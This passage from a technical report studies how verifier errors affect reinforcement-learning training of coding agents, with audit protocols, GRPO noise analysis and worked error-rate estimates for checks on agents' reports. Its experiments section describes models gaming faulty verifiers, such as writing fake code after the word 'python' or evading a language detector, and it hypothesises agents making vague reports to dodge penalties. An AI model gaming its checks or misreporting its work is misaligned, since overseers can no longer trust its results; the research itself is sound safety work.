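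The number of faulty tasks can differ from the number of wrongly penalised attempts, as one training task from Zhang and colleagues' audit shows. The task was to add a warning that pandas, a data-analysis library, will stop accepting a certain kind of input. The description doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two passed because they reproduced the developers' sentence, and four failed only that test. Counting tasks gives one fault here, while counting attempts would give up to four false penalties.

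To estimate the effect on attempts directly, Zhang and colleagues also disabled the suspect test conditions in 20 tasks that the model sometimes solved, then regraded 515 attempts that had received no reward. About 30% passed. Some of these may still have errors that only the disabled conditions would have caught, so someone would have to read a sample to estimate what share were wrongly rejected.

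### A protocol for reviewing attempts

A training team could combine the best features of these audits as follows:

1. Draw one random sample of penalised attempts and another of accepted attempts, from the same stretch of training.
2. Remove the verdicts and the verifier's output, then shuffle the two samples together.
3. Have two people independently judge each attempt against the task's instructions as correct, incorrect or undecidable. Let them run the code.
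4. Measure how often they agree before they discuss anything.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements, keeping "undecidable" for cases that the instructions leave open.
6. Reveal the verdict and the failing test, and record the cause of each false penalty.

The team needs the accepted attempts to calculate a false-penalty rate. Including them also keeps the verdict from biasing reviewers, who would know it in advance if they received only rejected work. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they checked their models' judgements of test conditions. Their two reviewers judged the 45 suspect conditions and 30 from tasks that the audit had kept, without knowing which were which. One reviewer considered 3 of the 30 unfair and the other considered 1 unfair, so they weren't objecting to everything.

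Some audits skip this precaution. For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), researchers checked a random 20% of the results that language models had scored, 272 in all, against the recorded verdicts and agreed with 261 (96%). The sampling was sound, but it is easier to agree with a verdict than to reach the same one independently, so the figure may overstate the models' accuracy. Reading a hidden test can influence a reviewer in the same way, because a name or wording can seem obvious once the reviewer has seen it. The protocol therefore shows reviewers the failing test only at the end.

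For a claim check, the reviewers also need the agent's log, and they should judge the report separately from the work.

*Agreement between reviewers.* Simple agreement can look high just because most rejected work is wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people review 200 attempts. Both call 30 correct and 150 incorrect. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls 10 of those correct. They therefore agree on 90% of the attempts. But each calls 20% of the attempts correct, so chance would give 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

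Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on whether a test condition was fair and 0.86 on whether a solution was correct. But they judged only solutions on which the audit had already reached a clear verdict, which should have made agreement easier. If kappa is low, the team should clarify its definition of correct work before reviewing more attempts.

Undecidable cases can be common. Of the 1,854 distinct passing solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, 37.3% were neither confirmed as wrong nor accepted by both of their models. Forcing reviewers to label such cases correct or incorrect gives a precise figure that means little. If reviewers judge 100 penalised attempts and find 20 correct, 70 incorrect and 10 undecidable, the team should report that between 20% and 30% of the penalties were false.

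A team with little reviewing time may want to concentrate on mixed groups, in which some attempts passed and others failed, since GRPO learns only from those. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs on the original tasks, unfair tasks that the starting model had never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of mixed groups. Unfair tasks that it had sometimes solved made up 19.5% of mixed groups. A team that oversamples mixed groups has to correct for this when it calculates an overall rate.

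### Repairing a task

Once reviewers have found an unfair test, the team can drop the task, loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the instructions. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, added requirements when they revised SWE-bench Pro. In one task, an agent that followed the instructions would report an application's name as `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`, so they added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. They discarded tasks whose tests checked how the developers happened to write their fix, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution.

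A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then solved the task from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This checks the tests against an independently written correct solution.

Repairs can also confirm that the test was at fault. Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 of the 588 tasks they attempted. Where they could compare the two versions, their starting model solved the repaired task 2.1 more times in eight attempts on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding one sentence raised its score from zero to seven out of eight. The researchers had rejected repairs that revealed the solution, though any extra information might still make a task easier.

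### Can models replace the reviewers?

Human review is slow. In Dan and colleagues' review, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task. Zhang and colleagues' audit by language models cost at least $1.30 per task, which excludes some of the model use.

Models did poorly in early tests at identifying unclear task descriptions. Badertdinov and colleagues compared several prompts against OpenAI's human labels. The strictest prompt had a precision of 0.83, meaning that people had also objected to 83% of the tasks it flagged. But its recall was 0.10, so it found only about 65 of the roughly 650 tasks that people had called unclear. The researchers still used it because they cared most about not discarding good tasks. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, since an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to label a task unclear.

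Newer models do much better on clear cases. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject, and flagged a task only if both models answered yes. In a trial on 206 tasks, this caught 89% of those that human audits had found unfair and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fair. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have wrongly flagged 18%. All three of OpenAI's annotators had agreed on the unfair tasks from SWE-bench, so the trial doesn't show how the models handle borderline cases.

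The two models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, which is consistent with the minimum of 16.4% from OpenAI's re-audit. To test the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen only the suspect requirements, then regraded 2,186 solutions that the original tests had rejected, and 61% passed. They also made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the rejected solutions for those tasks passed too. Most of these passing solutions came from five tasks. The researchers read a few of them and found that in four of the five tasks the solutions had missed a related case of the bug. A solution that passes a loosened test may therefore still be wrong, so 61% is an upper estimate of the share of rejections on the flagged tasks that were mistaken.

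OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* directly compares agents and people in an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated these by running tests and reading past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own view before seeing the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak rather than too strict, so neither count measures false penalties alone. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

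Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, compared an agent's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The agent found 14 of them. Its other 10 findings matched no fix, but the maintainers hadn't found every fault. The researchers checked 11 of the agent's findings on other tasks by hand and confirmed 8. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) likewise warns that agreement with known faults doesn't measure true precision, because a list of known faults is rarely complete.

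The accuracy of a model's verdicts on an agent's work depends heavily on how much of the session the model sees. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions between developers and agents, compared models' verdicts with human labels on 281 cases. A model that saw only the agent's output agreed with people 31.7% of the time and failed to recognise 64.9% of the completed work. With the full record of the session, agreement rose to 81.5% and the share of completed work it missed fell to 12.3%. These error rates are still too high for an audit meant to measure a false-penalty rate of a few percent.

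Models also seem worse at judging individual solutions, which a review of rejected attempts requires, than at spotting unfair tests. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Claude and GPT mostly agreed on which tasks had suspect tests, with a kappa of 0.80. They agreed less on whether individual solutions were correct, with a kappa of 0.50. Of the 1,854 solutions, GPT called 1,088 incorrect and Claude called 705 incorrect. Adding more models may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided the equivalent of about two independent votes.

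For now, it makes sense to have models search the whole collection for suspect tests and people judge a random sample of attempts. People also need to check tasks in which the models found no fault. Zhang and colleagues put 79 such tasks through their full procedure and found one confirmed fault and one disputed fault, although the same models did the rechecking. Dan and colleagues' results were less reassuring. They repaired 119 tasks by stating a requirement that the tests had left unstated, but only 25 of those repairs came from confirmed flags in their agent-assisted audits, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set.

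## Training with known error rates: how much noise a verifier may have

Repairs and audits rarely remove all of a verifier's errors, so a team has to decide whether the remaining errors are few enough for training. That depends partly on the false-penalty rate, a, and the false-acceptance rate, b, which is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier rewards. We assume for now that the team knows both rates.

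### Why learning depends on 1 − a − b

If the reward is 1 or 0, a correct attempt earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. With a = 10% and b = 5%, J is 0.85, so correct work still earns more than wrong work, but the gap is 15% smaller than with a perfect verifier. At J = 0, both earn the same on average, so the reward carries no information about which is better. Below 0, wrong work earns more, and training makes the agent worse.

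Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group. If w is the share of attempts at a task that are wrong, it changes during training at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Everything except J is positive, so only the sign of J determines whether wrong attempts become rarer or more common. A J between 0 and 1 changes only the speed. The researchers roughly estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

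They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts on individual attempts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each score below is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False-penalty rate | False-acceptance rate | J | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
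| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct solutions produced 40% of the normal gain. Training with one that accepted 70% of incorrect solutions produced 23%, although J was the same in both cases.

The σ in the formula may explain this. When few attempts are correct, false penalties leave almost all rewards at 0, so σ is small and dividing by it restores some of the lost signal. False acceptances reward some of the many wrong attempts, which makes σ larger. For a task that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives 52% of the normal learning speed with the false penalties and 23% with the false acceptances.

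The order reverses for a task that the model usually solves, where false penalties slow training more than false acceptances do. At a 90% success rate, the same false-penalty rate cuts the speed to 20% of normal, and the same false-acceptance rate cuts it to 53%. This matters for claim checks, because most reports are truthful. If 80% of reports are truthful, a 20% false-penalty rate reduces the speed to 67%, while a 20% false-acceptance rate reduces it to 87%.

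### One false penalty in a group of eight

The formula describes average behaviour over many groups, but a single false penalty can have a large effect on its own group. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The earlier example of eight correct attempts, one of them falsely penalised, left out the division. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or 0.331, so the scores are

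- penalised attempt: (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65
- each of the others: (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 = +0.38

In a group with four successes and four failures, each failure scores −1. The lone false penalty therefore pushes the model away from that attempt 2.65 times as hard as an ordinary failure in an evenly split group. In general, a lone penalty in a group of G attempts scores −√(G − 1), which is −3.87 for a group of 16. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives slightly smaller numbers, −2.47 and +0.35 for the group of eight.)

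Even if a verifier wrongly penalises only 1% of correct attempts, 7.7% of groups of eight correct attempts will contain at least one false penalty, assuming errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt got the same reward. This saves computing time, but it removes the all-correct groups that were scored correctly and keeps the ones with a false penalty.

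False penalties also make up a larger share of all penalties as the agent improves. When an agent solves a task 99% of the time and the false-penalty rate is 1%, about half of all penalties are false.

If false penalties fall on correct attempts at random, their effects cancel out over many groups, because every way of solving the task is penalised equally often. They still add noise to each update. Penalties that fall mainly on one kind of solution don't cancel out, because every update then pushes the model away from that kind of solution.

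A verifier that fails every attempt at a task does less harm than either, since it only wastes computing time.

### Experiments with random errors

Several teams have trained models with errors deliberately added to the rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, for example, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the rewards of all four attempts, so that correct answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. The model scored about 5% on the benchmark MATH-500 before training. Its peak score was 75.85% with no reversals and 72.02% with 40% of problems reversed. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

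Another of their experiments suggests that this apparent tolerance is partly due to the benchmark. They rewarded the same model for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it still reached 70.21% before declining. Much of the gain on this benchmark evidently didn't depend on a correct verifier, so the benchmark is a poor test of how accurate a verifier has to be. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with weaker reasoning, tolerated noise much less well. Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed at 30% reversals, although J was still 0.4.

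In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors that affect a whole group of attempts with errors that affect one attempt. They used short Python problems with three tests each. The next table gives the best average test score for each kind of error at a 10% error rate.

| What the errors reverse | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
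| Every result in a group of attempts | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test's results throughout a group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Every test result for one attempt | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Single test results | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors across a whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single attempts or test results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but both models show the same pattern.

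The group example helps explain this. Reversing every reward in an all-correct group produces eight zeros and no update, whereas reversing one produces the score of −2.65. In a mixed group, reversing every reward changes the sign of every score. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average score is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J when both error rates are p. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in individual attempts to do little beyond slowing training. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that these errors are the more harmful kind, at least for a fixed amount of training.

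Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group errors. Late in training, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean score at rates up to 20% and lost about two points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point. At 40%, the best score fell by 8.3 points.

Sandbox crashes and flaky tests usually affect single attempts, so results for errors that affect whole groups are too optimistic about them. A real verifier's errors may fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a maths checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem, though the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of it.

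### Does more training make up for noise?

If errors only slow learning, a team can compensate by training for longer. Rad and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this works, because all their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, with the noisy ones still behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested the idea on school-level maths by adding false penalties and false acceptances and giving two small models more attempts at each problem. Models trained with these errors remained less accurate than those trained without them, even with much more computing.

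One likely reason is that many teams add a *KL penalty*, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J moves this point closer to the starting model, so further training doesn't recover the lost performance.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on other training settings. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, independent random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues' *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026). Those runs had a KL penalty and a fixed length, but no *clipping*, a common limit on how far one update can move the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points. No single tolerable error rate can therefore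 apply to every model and training setup.

### Errors that an agent can learn to avoid or exploit

Random errors have no pattern for an agent to learn, but many real verifiers make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems, where they could always compute the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems.

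| The verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
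| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Predictable false acceptances did by far the most damage. When the verifier rewarded every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program and then give an arbitrary number. Training can collapse this way even if the false-acceptance rate starts very low, because the rate rises as the model learns the trick. When the word triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it.

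Predictable false penalties mostly had little effect on the score because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, and the false-penalty rate fell from nearly 100%.

A team that looked only at the score would see it improve slowly at first and end well. The team could miss that training with this verifier had also led the model to write in another language. The falling false-penalty rate would be misleading too, since nobody had repaired the verifier.

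An agent can't avoid a fault in the verifier if every solution triggers it, and may not find a way around one that most solutions trigger. In the pandas task described earlier, two of eight attempts passed by reproducing the developers' exact warning. Training on these attempts makes the memorised sentence more likely, which raises the score without making the agent better at writing warnings.

Wrong reference answers are another systematic error. Earlier work had suggested that models could learn almost as well from answers that were all wrong. In a blog post on research into this claim, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that the supposedly wrong answers included many correct ones. When models trained on answers properly checked to be wrong, accuracy fell by more than 9%, and changes to the training algorithm didn't prevent the loss. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss across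 five maths benchmarks of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

The experiments suggest how the common faults in agent environments would affect training. The last column gives predictions, since nobody has measured these effects separately in agents.

| Fault | Where the false penalties fall | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox crash or flaky test | Single attempts, more or less at random | Noisier updates and slower learning |
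| Missing package that every solution needs | Every attempt at the task | No learning from the task |
| Missing package that some solutions need | One kind of correct solution | The agent avoids that kind |
| Test that requires an unstated name | All solutions except those that guess it | The agent learns the name if an attempt ever hits on it |

### What a faulty claim check might teach

An agent can avoid a false penalty by making a weaker claim. Suppose a claim check reruns a flaky test suite and wrongly rejects 18% of truthful claims that all tests passed. The agent could instead write "I fixed the bug and tested the change", which gives the check nothing definite to compare with the rerun. It could also run fewer tests. If each reported test run has a 5% chance of a false penalty, an agent that reports three runs has a 14% chance of at least one.

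It is a hypothesis that training produces this behaviour, but a related experiment makes it plausible. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards for answers that the checker can't confirm. In one task, a model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it earned a reward only if it also supplied an input on which the function failed. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even when the function had a bug.

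Their basic prediction is that the model will keep looking for bugs if

(chance that the evidence is accepted) × (reward for accepted evidence) > (reward for the unchecked answer)

They tested this in seven settings covering logic puzzles, code and school maths. The model ended up bluffing on nearly every item in most runs that started well below the threshold, but in no run that started above it.

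The same comparison applies to reports. Suppose a truthful, specific claim earns R if the check accepts it, and a vague one earns v without a check. Specific claims earn more on average only if (1 − a) × R > v, where a is the false-penalty rate. With R = 1 and v = 0.9, that rate has to stay below 10%. If the reward scheme only deducts points for rejected claims, a vague report earns as much as an accepted specific one, so v equals R and any false-penalty rate above zero favours vagueness.

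Bottman and Oblomkov's control experiment is also relevant to flaky checks. They replaced the checker with a lottery that randomly accepted evidence at the model's initial success rate. With the real checker, the model could increase its reward by finding better evidence. In one setting slightly below the threshold, all four runs with the checker recovered after an early decline, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Random false penalties resemble the lottery because an honest agent can't reduce them by doing better work.

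Increasing the reward for specific claims would help only up to a point. When the reward for finding a bug was too high, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Too high a reward for specific claims could similarly encourage an agent to make ones it can't support, especially if the check sometimes accepts false claims.

The comparison with reports has limits. Bottman and Oblomkov's checker was accurate, and the evidence it rejected was wrong. Their models were small and gave a single answer, and their version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, which moves the threshold. A team could test the hypothesis directly by adding false penalties to a reliable claim check, then counting the checkable claims in each report and the tests the agent runs.

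### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows a and b, it can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call one such method a *backward correction*. The standard formula for a reward r of 0 or 1 is

corrected reward = (r − b) / (1 − a − b)

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, because r averages 1 − a for correct attempts and b for wrong ones. With a = 10% and b = 2%, an accepted attempt gets 1.11 and a rejected one gets −0.02. With a = 50% and b = 40%, the values are 6 and −4. The averages are still 1 and 0, but individual rewards become so extreme that learning is very noisy.

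Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, because it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any uniform shift or scaling. Gupta and Joshi therefore explain that the correction has to come after those steps. Egashira and colleagues point out that it then amounts to a change in the learning rate. It can make up for slow learning but can't identify which penalties were false.

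Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-penalty rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method estimates this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections. When the checker's false penalties depended on the answer's format, training scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With the errors of real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimated error rates from a labelled sample and gained up to 6.7 points on maths.

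These methods work best when error rates are similar across tasks, which is unlikely for coding agents. In the earlier example, 20 bad verifiers among 1,000 tasks gave an average false-penalty rate of 1%. A correction based on that average would change the rewards by only about 1% and do almost nothing about the 20 bad tasks. Removing or repairing those tasks would work much better. The forward correction failed on wrong reference answers even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

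A more direct approach is to recheck rejected work and change the reward when the second check accepts it. Xu and colleagues' TinyV does this for maths with a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to each training step's time. A coding team could rerun rejected work in a fresh sandbox, but this would correct only the wrong rejections that a rerun can reveal.

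Like the any-pass rule for tests, rechecking only rejections can turn correct penalties into false acceptances. Suppose a verifier initially rejects a = 10% of correct work and accepts b = 2% of incorrect work. If the second check reverses 80% of the false penalties and 3% of the correct ones, a falls to 2% and b rises to about 5%. J (1 − a − b) improves from 0.88 to 0.93. This is worthwhile if the new false acceptances are random, but not if the agent can learn to trigger them.

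### How far the results apply to agents

Gupta and Joshi searched for studies published up to September 2026 and found none that measured how verifier errors affect training in agentic tasks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Bottman and Oblomkov's paper, published in November, doesn't fill this gap because its models don't take a series of actions in an environment.

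Agent training provides some related evidence, such as KAT-Coder's sandbox failures. But J describes only errors in the final verdict, whereas those failures also changed what the agent saw while it was working, and correcting the reward can't undo that.

Slow learning also takes more computing time for agents, because a coding agent may need many minutes for each rollout, while a maths model can produce another answer quickly. If a noisy verifier doubles the number of attempts needed, a team may run out of computing time before its agent catches up with a run with an error-free verifier. An error rate that looks harmless in a long maths experiment could therefore lower the agent's final result.

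## Estimating the error rate of a claim check: a worked calculation

A team with a real claim check has to estimate its false-penalty rate, a, and its false-acceptance rate, b, from samples, whereas researchers who add noise to rewards choose both rates. The example below is invented, but a team could follow the same steps with its own data.

A claim check has judged 10,000 reports from an agent training on coding and web-research tasks. It accepted 8,800 and penalised 1,200. The team reruns the check on every penalised report in a fresh sandbox. The verdict changes for 180 reports, and in each case the log shows that the agent saw a passing run. Reviewers then audit a random 200 of the other 1,020 penalised reports, using the blind protocol described earlier, and find 30 truthful. They also audit a random 200 of the accepted reports and find 4 untrue.

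### From counts to rates

1. Repeating the check reveals 180 false penalties.
2. In the audit of the remaining penalties, 30 of 200 reports (15%) are truthful. Applied to all 1,020, this gives 153 more.
3. The total is 333 false penalties, which leaves 867 correct ones.
4. In the audit of accepted reports, 4 of 200 (2%) are untrue. Applied to all 8,800, this gives 176 false acceptances and 8,624 correct ones.

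| | Accepted | Penalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | 8,624 | 333 | 8,957 |
| **Untrue** | 176 | 867 | 1,043 |
| **Total** | 8,800 | 1,200 | 10,000 |

The rates follow from the table:

- False-penalty rate: a = 333 / 8,957 = 3.7%
- False share of penalties: 333 / 1,200 = 28%
- False-acceptance rate: b = 176 / 1,043 = 17%
- J = 1 − a − b = 0.79

The first two figures count the same 333 reports, but differ by a factor of seven because there are about seven times as many truthful reports as penalties. An agent that always reports truthfully would lose its reward 3.7% of the time, and this is the figure to use in J. The 28% is the share of penalties given to truthful reports, which is useful for judging whether a single penalty is correct.

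The false share is a poor way to compare checks because it rises as an agent becomes more honest. About 10% of the reports in this case are untrue. If that fell to 2% and the check kept the same error rates, it would impose about 364 false penalties and 166 correct ones in the next 10,000 reports, and the false share would rise to 69%.

Overall accuracy is misleading too. This check gives the right verdict on 95% of reports, but a check that accepted every report would be right on 90% of them, even though its J is 0.

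The team also has to decide which version of the check to measure. If the team builds the repeat run and the log lookup into the check and restores the 180 rewards, 153 false penalties remain. The false-penalty rate drops to 1.7%, and 15% of the remaining penalties are false.

### The interval around the 15%

Another random sample of 200 reports would probably not contain exactly 30 truthful ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly when errors are rare. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, this interval captures it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

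They recommend several alternatives, including the *Wilson interval*, which comes from Wilson's *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927). For X cases in a sample of n, with p = X/n and z = 1.96, it is

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

For 30 truthful reports in 200, the Wilson interval is 15.7% ± 4.9 points, or 10.7% to 20.6%. Its centre is slightly above 15% because the formula in effect adds about two truthful and two untrue reports to the sample. In the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), the Wilson interval was more accurate than the textbook one, which was among the worst methods tested.

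Applying the interval to the 1,020 reports and adding the 180 gives between 289 and 390 false penalties. This puts the false-penalty rate between 3.2% and 4.3%, and the false share between 24% and 33%. The audit of accepted reports hardly affects the false-penalty rate, which would fall only to 3.6% even if every accepted report were truthful.

### Only four untrue reports

The false-acceptance rate is much less certain, because each untrue report found in the audit of accepted reports represents 44 others, and there are only about 1,000 untrue reports in total. If the reviewers had found three untrue reports instead of four, b would be 13%, and if they had found five, it would be 20%.

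| Audit of accepted reports | Share untrue, 95% range | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 untrue in 200 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 7% to 34% | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| 20 untrue in 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 12% to 24% | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| None untrue in 200 | 0% to 1.5% | 0% to 13% | 0.83 to 0.96 |

The last row uses the *rule of three*, the 3/n limit applied earlier to clean reference-fix runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credited it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If each report has a chance r of being untrue, the chance of finding no untrue reports among n is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The risk could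 still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

So an audit that found nothing wrong with 200 accepted reports would still allow a false-acceptance rate of 13%. Showing that b is below 5% would take about 580 accepted reports without a single untrue one. (The rule of three is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval would be 1.9% instead of 1.5%.)

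Auditing no accepted reports would be worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by transaction agents in which an automated judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Without those human reviews, no adjustment to the judge's 0% flag rate could have recovered the true defect rate.

The team could estimate b with less work by giving the check reports that the team knows are untrue. For example, it could take 200 real sessions and change each report to claim that a failed test passed. If the check accepted 34 of the 200, the estimate of b would be 17%, with an interval of 12% to 23%, which is narrower than the interval from auditing 1,000 accepted reports. However, agents' own false claims may be harder to detect than invented ones, so this method can only supplement the audit.

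### Sampling by task type

The 15% is an average and may hide large differences. Suppose that 816 of the 1,020 penalties came from coding and 204 from web research, and that the audit sample has the same proportions:

| Task type | Penalties | Audited | Truthful | Estimated false penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 816 | 160 | 14 (8.75%) | 71 |
| Web research | 204 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 82 |

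Web research accounts for a fifth of these penalties but more than half of the false ones. If it produced 1,000 of the 10,000 reports, its false-penalty rate is about 9.5%. The rate for coding is 3.1%, or 0.9% once the team restores the 180 rewards, all of which were for coding tasks. (These figures assume that 2% of accepted reports are untrue in both types.)

The audit included only 40 web-research reports, so the 40% estimate for that type has an interval of 26% to 55%. The next audit could use *stratified sampling*, in which the team chooses how many reports to draw from each type. With 100 reports of each type, the same 40% estimate would have an interval of 31% to 50%, and the overall estimate would be only slightly less precise than before.

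The team then has to weight the results by the number of penalties in each type. If reviewers found that 9 of 100 sampled coding reports and 40 of 100 sampled web-research reports were truthful, the raw share would be 49 in 200, or 24.5%. The correct estimate is 9% of 816 plus 40% of 204, which is about 155 false penalties, or 15.2% of the 1,020 penalties.

An auditor can stratify accepted reports too, for example by whether the log contains any evidence for the claim. Reports without such evidence are probably untrue more often, so auditing more of them would find more untrue reports for the same effort.

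### Errors that cluster within a task

The intervals so far assume that each audited report is independent evidence. Reports on the same task often aren't, because one flaky suite or one badly written condition can affect them all. Kish's *design effect*, which Anglin uses for texts written by the same person, reduces the sample to an effective size of

n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

Here B is the number of reports per task, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same task. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimated a ρ of 0.53 in maths, so eight attempts at one problem gave about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent attempts. The correlation was close to zero for some simple formatting problems, such as units, but between 0.38 and 0.69 for answers with more structure, such as fractions and intervals. Correlated errors require a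 wider interval around the estimated error rate, whatever causes the correlation.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for claim checks, so we borrow 0.53. Suppose the 200 penalised reports in the audit come from 50 tasks, four from each. The design effect is then 2.59, so the 200 reports carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. The interval for the 15% widens to between 9% and 25%, and the upper end of the interval for the false-penalty rate rises from 4.3% to 4.8%.

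If the audit's accepted reports cluster in the same way, up to 8.1% of accepted reports could be untrue. The false-acceptance rate could then be as high as 45%, and J as low as 0.51.

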